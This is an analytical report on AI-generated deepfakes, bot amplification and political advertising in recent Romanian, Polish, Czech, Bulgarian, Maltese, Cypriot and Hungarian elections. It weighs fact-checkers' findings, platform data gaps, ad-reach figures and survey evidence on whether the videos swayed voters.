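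Before the repeat election of May 2025, Funky Citizens looked for the same pattern on the candidates' Facebook, Instagram and TikTok accounts between 1 and 23 April. Its *Romania's Elections Overview* (2025) identifies former prime minister Victor Ponta as the clearest case. Instagram posts normally receive one comment for every 20 to 100 likes, but his received one for every three likes. On TikTok, some of his videos had nearly 90,000 likes but only a few thousand views. After his campaign complained, TikTok reportedly removed more than 16,000 fake accounts that followed him.

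Funky Citizens also found that followers and reactions rose at the same time for Ponta, Nicușor Dan and Crin Antonescu between 20 and 22 April, and concluded that someone was amplifying them across platforms. Part of the rise could be innocent, because 20 April was Easter Sunday. The like counts are much harder to explain innocently, but they aren't evidence of who paid for the likes. Ponta and Dan said bots were attacking them, and a rival could buy a candidate fake followers to make him look like a cheat.

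In the April bulletin, Funky Citizens identified AI in only one of 14 groups of misleading stories, which involved a fabricated video of Ponta and Dan discussing past floods. For the period after the first round on 4 May, Funky Citizens' *Romania Between Elections* (2025) reports a "notable increase" in attempts to use AI-generated content to smear Dan, who had reached the run-off. It also mentions deepfakes involving the interior minister. The most common type of reported post in that period was still real footage that people had illegally filmed in the voting booth to show their choice.

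The bulletin doesn't quantify the increase. Funky Citizens sorted links by story, so an AI-generated video smearing Dan and a typed rumour about him could fall into the same category. That system works well for following a conspiracy theory from week to week, but it can't show what share of the links involved AI. Dan won the run-off on 18 May.

### Poland and Czechia: politicians' faces in investment scams

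Many of the deepfakes that CEDMO recorded in 2025 were made to steal money. CEDMO's *Poland's 2025 presidential election* (2025) describes online scams that used the likenesses of both leading candidates, Rafał Trzaskowski of the governing party and the eventual winner, Karol Nawrocki, whom the opposition party Law and Justice (PiS) backed. Some of these scams used deepfakes. According to CEDMO, people lose money or personal data to the scams and may also come to associate the candidate with fraud.

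CEDMO adds that some evidence connects these materials with Russian disinformation. The fact-checks it cites include one by its member Demagog.pl on a deepfake in which Trzaskowski speaks with the voice of Grzegorz Braun, another candidate. Demagog.pl says Russians had copied and spread that video, which does not establish that they made it. Another fact-check covers a deepfake of President Andrzej Duda claiming that Trzaskowski had hidden money. CEDMO groups both videos with the scams, but one that accuses a candidate of hiding money could just as well be a political attack.

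Polish politicians also used AI themselves. Agnieszka Soin, a PiS member of parliament, shared a generated picture of young women holding a banner for Nawrocki, and similar images with the slogan "Youth for Nawrocki" were popular. Demagog.pl's *AI on the Polish Campaign Trail* treats such pictures of invented supporters as image-building and calls AI "a tool, not a game-changer" in its subtitle. That is a reasonable reading of the examples, although the pictures alone don't show whether they changed any votes. They are mildly deceptive, because a viewer who takes the women for actual supporters gets a false idea of who backs Nawrocki.

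On election day in Poland, people used joke images to campaign despite the election silence. Roller skates stood for Nawrocki, while Prince Polo wafers, Raffaello chocolates and the word "bonjour" stood for Trzaskowski, whose first name is Rafał. Some of the images were AI-generated, but ordinary photographs would have worked just as well. The images contained no false statements, so fact-checkers had nothing to refute. In Slovakia, the silence had instead made official replies to a fake vaguer.

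Czechia's parliamentary election of October 2025 produced a clearer case of fraud. Before the vote, CEDMO recorded fake investment advertisements with deepfakes of the interior minister, Vít Rakušan, of Alena Schillerová from the opposition movement ANO, and of Tomio Okamura, who leads the far-right SPD. Fraudsters had earlier used the president, Petr Pavel, the prime minister, Petr Fiala, the finance minister, Zbyněk Stanjura, and ANO's leader, Andrej Babiš. They used politicians from both the government and the opposition, so they were probably choosing faces that every Czech would recognise rather than trying to help one side.

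Whether a hub counts these advertisements greatly affects how much AI a campaign seems to contain. Counting them adds crime that would have gone on without an election, but excluding them leaves out some of the deepfakes of politicians that voters are most likely to see. CEDMO's concern about trust also remains untested. In its September survey of 2,796 Czechs, 91% did not believe that politicians keep their promises, and there is no way to tell how much the scams contributed to such general distrust.

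CEDMO gave other Czech examples of false claims that spread widely, with no mention of AI. One was that postal voting would let more than a million Czechs in the United States, and another million elsewhere, take part. Only 10,905 people had applied for postal voting documents, yet 46% of respondents found the claim credible after the official figure was published. Another example was a video by the SPD candidate Jiří Fořt, which made false claims about Ukrainian children and payments to their families and had more than 650,000 views.

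### Bulgaria, Malta and Cyprus in 2026

In July 2026, Cesarini compared the hubs' findings from four elections that spring. He calls AI one of the defining features of all four, but the details he gives support this claim much better for Hungary and Malta than for the other two.

In Bulgaria, by his account, AI played only a minor direct part in the election campaign's stories, except in a smear campaign that used AI-generated content against a woman journalist. As in Romania, the manipulation was mostly in how messages spread, and BROD's main concern was automated distribution. It found nearly 49,000 posts in 42 coordinated Telegram channels, and the volume rose by 75% from February to March.

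Malta had more AI-generated content, but less was at stake. Mass-produced images and videos ridiculed politicians from both main parties, and those against the opposition Nationalists focused on their leader. Few viewers would mistake a cartoonish video for a news report, so rating it "false" would tell them little. Any harm would come from the amount and repetition of such content, which fact-checks of single items do not measure.

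In Cyprus, investigators found mostly conventional editing, as in the "Videogate" affair. In a second scandal, "Sandygate", a candidate of the party Volt alleged corruption and abuse. Fact-checkers traced the supposed evidence to a German quiz website, a documentary by the broadcaster ARTE and machine-translated text. Identifying those sources was more useful than an AI detector's score would have been, because the documentary footage was genuine.

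Cesarini gives no count of AI-generated items for any of these countries, and each hub decided for itself what to look for. His ranking of the three is plausible, but it summarizes expert impressions.

### What researchers could not see

To measure AI's share directly, a hub would need a random sample of public posts about the election. The sample would not have to be huge. If 60 posts out of 1,000 were AI-generated, the true share would probably lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, provided the coders recognised the synthetic ones. Getting a complete pool to draw from is difficult because the platforms decide how much of it researchers can search.

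BROD ran into this limit in Bulgaria. Meta's Content Library gives researchers access to public posts only from pages with at least 15,000 followers and profiles with at least 25,000. According to Cesarini, BROD found that these thresholds excluded 291 Bulgarian-language posts about the election, from 210 different producers. The posts had more than 12 million views in total, or over 41,000 each on average. The German TikTok account with four viral videos and otherwise tiny audiences also suggests that follower count is a poor guide to reach. Cesarini does not mention how many of the 291 posts were false or AI-generated. The finding that AI played little part in Bulgaria is therefore most reliable for the larger accounts.

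Advertising archives also have gaps. In Malta, MedDMO found that Google had filed hundreds of election advertisements from the Labour Party's media company under headings such as "Travel and Tourism", so anyone who searched only the political category would have missed them.

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act is meant to help by giving researchers a right to publicly available data from the largest platforms. Telegram, the centre of the pro-Kremlin network in Bulgaria, falls outside the Act's strictest obligations. Democracy Reporting International met restrictive terms, long delays and incomplete data when it sought access from companies the article does cover. It sued X after the company refused its request. The Berlin Regional Court recognised the researchers' right to the data and held that they could sue outside the country where the platform has its headquarters. A hub in Sofia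 or Prague could make the same argument in its own country's courts, but the Berlin ruling does not bind them, and an election campaign may end before a court rules.

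## Measuring reach and public reaction: Hungary 2026

Unusually, researchers knew who had published many of the AI-generated videos in Hungary's 2026 campaign. Fidesz, which had governed for 16 years under Viktor Orbán, faced Péter Magyar's Tisza party on 12 April. Fidesz politicians and their allies posted AI videos on their own Facebook pages, where anyone could see the play counts. They also ran many of the videos as ads, which left records in Meta's public ad library. Demény and colleagues collected the play counts and ad records for the HDMO report *Synthetic Influence*, published two days before the vote, and added a national survey. Fidesz lost heavily, so researchers can also use the case to check whether videos that reached a large audience influenced voters.

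### Who used AI video

The most active publisher was the National Resistance Movement (NEM), a new group allied to Fidesz. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief based on the work of the fact-checking site Lakmusz, reports that one of NEM's founders stood on Fidesz's party list. NEM's videos showed Magyar taking orders from the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, and muttering in a straitjacket. Months earlier, the government's AI commissioner had said that AI had no place in a campaign, according to Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025).

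Anonymous accounts added to the volume of pro-government videos. In March, *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán* (Lee and Roache, 2026) identified 34 TikTok accounts that attacked Magyar, sometimes with videos of talking animals. By 10 April, Lakmusz had found 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages with at least 3,000 pro-government videos between them (*A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints*). Similar video lengths and posting patterns suggested a single network, but Lakmusz could not establish who ran it. TikTok deleted accounts, but new ones replaced them.

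Russian operations had smaller audiences. Lakmusz examined three smear stories on new news sites that the Gnida Project attributed to Storm-1516, the operation also active in Germany. Two of the stories reached around 100,000 users through Facebook advertisements, and none appeared in the mainstream media.

On the opposition side, Demény and colleagues found one significant user of AI video, the Democratic Coalition. Ellenszél, a news outlet linked to that party, published six very realistic videos between 4 and 7 February. In each, supposed Hungarians living abroad say they will vote for Orbán or Fidesz, then laugh mockingly. The party wanted to abolish voting rights for Hungarians living abroad. The videos are not deepfakes, because the people in them are invented, but a viewer could easily take them for real interviews.

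### Deceptive videos and plainly unreal ones

The clearest deceptive deepfake came from Balázs Orbán, Fidesz's campaign director, on 28 October 2025. It showed Magyar at a lectern, talking about pension cuts in sentences that other people had said and he never had. *AI-alapú manipuláció* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), the Hungarian edition of the report, describes those people as loosely connected to Tisza at most. Magyar announced a criminal complaint. Two weeks earlier, the Fidesz parliamentary group had posted real footage of a Magyar rally, altered so that he seemed to smash a cardboard figure of Orbán on stage. AFP's fact-check of that video is dated 17 November, five weeks after the post.

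Most of the campaign's AI videos were much less likely to fool anyone. One was a cartoon in which a fox warns other animals about a property tax. Viktor Orbán posted another, in which von der Leyen telephones Magyar in a dark, cinematic scene, and wrote that AI had made it. Lakmusz considered such videos easy to recognise as AI and decided not to fact-check them. A count of fact-checks would therefore miss some of the AI content that Hungarians played most often.

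Even within one hub, researchers disagreed about what counts as obviously AI-generated. In February, two Fidesz pages posted a 33-second video in which a girl waits for her father to come home from a war while his captors execute him. Demény and colleagues call it "fully realistic", but Lakmusz lists it among the videos that viewers could clearly recognise as AI. Both descriptions may be fair, since footage can look convincing even when the story is plainly fiction. But counting realistic videos will produce a different total from counting videos likely to deceive viewers.

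Some videos also combined an implausible AI-generated scene with a more believable falsehood. In one NEM video, Magyar breaks into a young couple's home with Tisza's defence expert, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, and they drag the man off to the army. The video includes a real clip of Ruszin-Szendi apparently calling for conscription, but Fidesz's youth wing had cut the start of his sentence, in which he said that the situation did not require it. The clip is therefore a cheapfake, and a viewer who recognised that the break-in was AI-generated could still believe it.

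### How advertisements passed the ban

Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU just before new EU transparency rules took effect on 10 October 2025. In Hungary, Fidesz had the most to lose from this decision. According to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the "post-reality" and post-advertisement era* (2026), the party and its affiliates, including government agencies, spent €9.2 million on the two companies' platforms in the first nine months of 2025, 87% of all political ad spending on those platforms in the country.

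Political Capital used Meta's ad library to track advertisements that got through Meta's review. The library shows how many versions of an advertisement ran, when they ran, how many users each reached and whether Meta later classified them as political. Meta reviews an advertisement when it starts and sometimes again while it is running. The second review seemed more thorough, but it often caught some versions of a video and left near-identical ones online. Advertisers exploited this by running many versions at once and relaunching whatever Meta removed. They also opened new pages with no advertising history, left out recognisable politicians, or presented the message as a cartoon or a family drama. AI-generated video seemed to pass review more easily than other material, but Political Capital gives no rejection rates to show by how much.

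Meta classified NEM's Christmas video as political only after its advertisements had finished running, on 1 January. Parties also ran political advertisements themselves. In a Lakmusz digest, EDMO reports 457 from Fidesz, Tisza and the Democratic Coalition in the first six weeks of 2026.

The ban still removed most of the advertising money. Fidesz and its affiliates had averaged about €1 million a month before the ban, while NEM spent at least 24 million forints (about €62,000) in the first month after it. NEM was only one advertiser, but about 16 advertisers would have had to spend that much to match the earlier average.

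### Plays, users and people

Demény and colleagues give these figures for the main pro-government videos. They took some of the counts in March 2026, so later totals may be higher.

| Video | Publisher and date | Plays | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | NEM, October 2025 | 28 million | 6, reaching 600,000 to 1 million users each |
| "Tisza Santa Claus" with harmful gifts | NEM, December 2025 | 17 million | 7, reaching at least 1.9 million users |
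| Zelensky tracks users of Tisza's app | NEM, November 2025 | 10 million | 12, reaching 400,000 to 640,000 users each |
| Magyar conscripts a young man | NEM, October 2025 | 10 million | 30 |
| Magyar in a straitjacket | NEM, October 2025 | 7.4 million | 6, reaching 425,000 to 607,000 users each |
| Von der Leyen telephones Magyar | NEM, February 2026 | 3.7 million | 15, several reaching over 400,000 users |
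| Execution of a soldier | Two Fidesz pages, February 2026 | 700,000 and 818,000 | None mentioned |
| Magyar on pension cuts | Balázs Orbán, October 2025 | 500,000 | None mentioned |

The video most likely to deceive had the fewest plays, and the cartoon had 56 times as many. Advertising probably explains much of the difference, since NEM paid to promote all its AI videos.

A video's play count can also exceed the number of people who saw it. The Hungarian edition mostly counts how often a video was "started", and Facebook starts videos automatically as users scroll. One person can account for many starts, including some that last a second. The cartoon's 28 million plays average about three and a half for each of Hungary's 8.1 million registered voters, but many voters will never have seen it.

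The ad library is more useful because it counts unique users, but only for one advertisement at a time. Someone who saw three versions of a video appears in all three figures. If *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the audiences of the separate advertisements, then:

largest *r* ≤ users reached by all the advertisements ≤ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

For the cartoon, this gives a range from 1 million users, if the same people saw all six versions, to 5.6 million, if nobody saw more than one.

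The Santa Claus video had 17 million plays, and its advertisements reached "at least" 1.9 million unique users. That would be about nine plays per user if everyone had seen it through the advertisements, but people also saw it outside them, so the true average is unknown. According to the Hungarian edition, the 1.9 million comes from aggregating the library's data. If the researchers added up seven audiences, 1.9 million is the most that the advertisements could have reached, and "at least" should be "at most". A sum seems more likely, because a single advertisement with that audience would have been about twice as large as any other NEM advertisement in the report.

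A more obvious case in Lakmusz's digest is a Facebook profile under the name Károly, with a photograph of a young Russian businessman, that ran more than 30 advertisements for over 2 million forints and "reached more than 7 million users". That would be almost as many people as the whole electorate, for about €5,000 at the exchange rate Lakmusz used for NEM, so the total almost certainly counts the same users many times.

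The problem is easiest to see in Pest County District 5, where the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, was standing. Two pages of unknown origin, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", aimed 473 advertisements for AI-generated war videos only at that district. The district has about 76,000 eligible voters, but four of the videos had between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each, or 2.4 to 2.8 plays per voter. A video with 200,000 plays could have reached 20,000 people who played it ten times each on average, or 60,000 who played it a little over three times. Some of the viewers may also have been too young to vote.

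Demény and colleagues are right to call this significant reach for such a small area. Comparing the district's result with those of similar districts would be a sensible next step, but it would not isolate the videos' effect, because other pages were also advertising there for Tuzson, and some promoted candidates of smaller opposition parties against Tisza's.

### What people said they had seen

The pollster Medián interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone for Political Capital between 23 and 26 March 2026. Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal* explains that Medián weighted the sample by gender, age, education and type of settlement to match census data. The survey found that 73% had seen political videos on social media that they believed AI had generated or manipulated. Of those, 52% had at times been unsure whether a video was real. Another 37% figure refers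 to people who had at some point believed a video and later learned that it was AI-generated or manipulated, but the published accounts differ on which respondents it covers.

In both language editions, the main text gives the 37% as a share of "respondents", which normally means everyone interviewed. But the figure directly follows one for people who had seen such videos, and in a July 2026 study Political Capital describes it as a share of that smaller group. About 370 of the 1,000 interviewees had been fooled if the 37% refers to everyone, and about 270 if it refers only to those who had seen the videos. Political Capital also writes there that the videos left "another 52%" uncertain, which implies that the two groups don't overlap. But the same person could have been fooled on one occasion and unsure on another, and nothing in the April report supports adding the two figures.

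The 37% does not measure how many people the campaign deceived, whatever its base. Demény and colleagues describe the question as covering any video, so a fake advertisement for a medicine would count. The figure also excludes anyone who believed a fake and never found out.

The 73% has a similar weakness, because people can report only the videos that they recognised, or thought they recognised, as AI. Among Tisza supporters the share was 88%, and among Fidesz supporters 53%. Leaving aside people who mistook real footage for AI:

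share reporting AI videos = share who saw any × share of those who recognised one

If 90% of both groups had seen at least one AI video, then 98% of the exposed Tisza supporters recognised one, but only 59% of the exposed Fidesz supporters did. Someone completely convinced by the pension deepfake could honestly have answered that they had never seen an AI video. Alternatively, both groups may be equally good at recognising AI videos, but fewer Fidesz supporters may have seen any. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Reported exposure also fell with age and rose with education, so differences in age and education between the two parties' voters may account for part of the gap.

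Most respondents (63%) said they could recognise such videos, but only 14% thought the average user could. Demény and colleagues conclude that people overestimate their own ability. That is plausible, but Medián did not show anyone a video, so respondents may instead have underestimated other users.

CEDMO's surveys give much lower figures for neighbouring countries. Between 32% and 36% of Czechs and between 39% and 41% of Slovaks report seeing deepfake videos online, according to CEDMO, whose examples date mostly from early 2025. The Hungarian figure is about twice as high, but it is not directly comparable. Hungarians answered during the last weeks of a campaign full of AI video, and their question described the videos instead of relying on the word "deepfake", which many people do not understand. In another CEDMO survey, of more than 3,000 Czechs, half did not know what a deepfake was,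 and 35% said they had come across one, according to CNN Prima News' *Průzkum*.

Better technology could also make such figures misleading. CEDMO found that Czechs mostly look for speech that doesn't match the lips, unnatural voices and flickering light. As generators stop making these mistakes, people may report fewer deepfakes while seeing more of them.

### A "massive" impact and a lost election

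Before the vote, Demény and colleagues wrote that the survey had confirmed a "massive" impact; the Hungarian edition uses the milder *jelentős* ("significant"). The results support neither description, because none of the reported questions measured whether a video had changed anyone's opinion. MCC Brussels (2026), a think tank linked to the Orbán government, had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but it made a fair point in March when it complained that claims of an AI-driven democratic emergency often came without evidence.

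Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of 199 seats, against 36.3% and 52 seats for Fidesz. In *Hungary's 2026 Election*, written after the vote, Krekó, Demény and the same three colleagues were more cautious than before, calling the AI-driven manipulation "only partially successful" in swaying opinion. Political Capital's April paper on the advertising ban instead took Fidesz's 36% as a sign that the campaign had a significant impact. But Fidesz had won four elections in a row and would have kept many of its voters without any AI videos, though nobody knows how many.

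Krekó and colleagues attribute the limited success mainly to public disapproval. In the March survey, 90% called the use of AI-generated or manipulated videos in politics entirely unacceptable. An earlier poll complicates this explanation, because people can reject the practice and still blame the other side for it. In November 2025, the Publicus Institute interviewed 1,002 people, and about eight in ten regarded such campaign videos as election fraud, according to Telex's *Eight out of ten Hungarians consider campaign videos made with AI election fraud* (2025). Yet 47% of Fidesz supporters thought Tisza was the party more likely to use AI misleadingly.

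Disapproval may not protect the target either. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for a politician even among viewers who suspected a fake. Demény and colleagues had made much the same argument before the election. If that argument is right, disapproval can explain the failure only if the videos reduced support for Fidesz more than support for Magyar. In an interview, *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (Teczár, 2026), Ágnes Urbán, who directs the media research group Mérték, says most Facebook commenters objected to such content, even on pro-government pages. This is some reason to think the videos hurt Fidesz more, but commenters are not a representative sample of voters, and Tisza's supporters may have gone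 to those pages to complain.

Urbán also thinks the advertising ban was extremely important. Krekó, in the same interview, is less sure that more advertisements would have worked, because Fidesz outspent every other party in Europe in 2024 and still did worse than it had hoped. The ban is a good explanation for why Fidesz lost its dominance online, but a weaker one for why the AI videos failed to persuade, since the most popular videos got past the ban and were played tens of millions of times.

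The order of events supports a simpler explanation, that the AI campaign had to reverse an existing disadvantage. In June 2025, months before the videos in the table, Medián found that 53% of Hungarians considered Magyar a competent potential prime minister, against 44% for Orbán. The campaign's central message was also losing support. According to surveys cited in Political Capital's July study, the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. The videos might have slowed that fall, but they did not stop it.

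In the March survey, 53% of undecided voters rejected the claim that Ukraine was trying to draw Hungary into the war, and 23% accepted it. But more of them blamed the Ukrainian government for the tensions between the two countries (37%) than blamed their own government (28%). Fidesz's anti-Ukrainian campaign may have had some effect on this group, but it used television, posters and speeches as well as AI videos, and the survey cannot show what the videos added.

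### Labels, advertising and the AI Act

Demény and colleagues want platforms to monitor the largest political accounts, at least during campaigns, and make sure AI-generated content on them is labelled. Deepfakes should be eligible for advertising only if they are labelled and clearly harmless. Developers of AI tools should add machine-readable marks that work across platforms and support better detectors, and politicians should label every AI video, however small the altered part. After the election, Krekó and colleagues kept most of these recommendations but asked regulators to focus on content meant to deceive, such as deepfakes of opponents made without their consent. They also pointed to Denmark's approach, which requires a person's consent, and to a code of conduct on deepfakes that Italian parties signed.

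Labels are popular; in a Czech poll from spring 2026 by Katrňáková and Marek, 93% agreed that people should disclose their use of AI in texts and images. But the Hungarian case supports the advertising proposal more than it supports labelling, because paid promotion gave NEM's videos much of their reach. A label could have helped viewers of the pension deepfake, but it would have been of little use to viewers of a cartoon fox. To refuse unlabelled deepfakes as advertisements, Meta would still have to recognise them, and it already had trouble recognising political messages.

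At the time of the vote, Hungarian law did not require anyone to label AI-generated content. Producing a fake recording that could damage someone's reputation is a crime in Hungary, but a prosecution comes too late to help a candidate during a campaign.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets labelling rules for those who develop AI systems and those who use them to make content. In April, Demény and colleagues wrote that these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, sixteen weeks after the election. Under them, Balázs Orbán's office would have had to disclose that the pension video was a deepfake if the office had generated it. The Act defines a deepfake as content that would falsely appear authentic, so its duty to disclose deepfakes might not cover the cartoon.

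The Act also does not cover platforms that only distribute other people's videos. The Digital Services Act requires the largest of these platforms to reduce risks to elections but does not require labels. The Commission's second draft of a code of practice on marking AI-generated content, published in March 2026, has the same gap, so Demény and colleagues ask the EU to impose binding duties on distributors as well.
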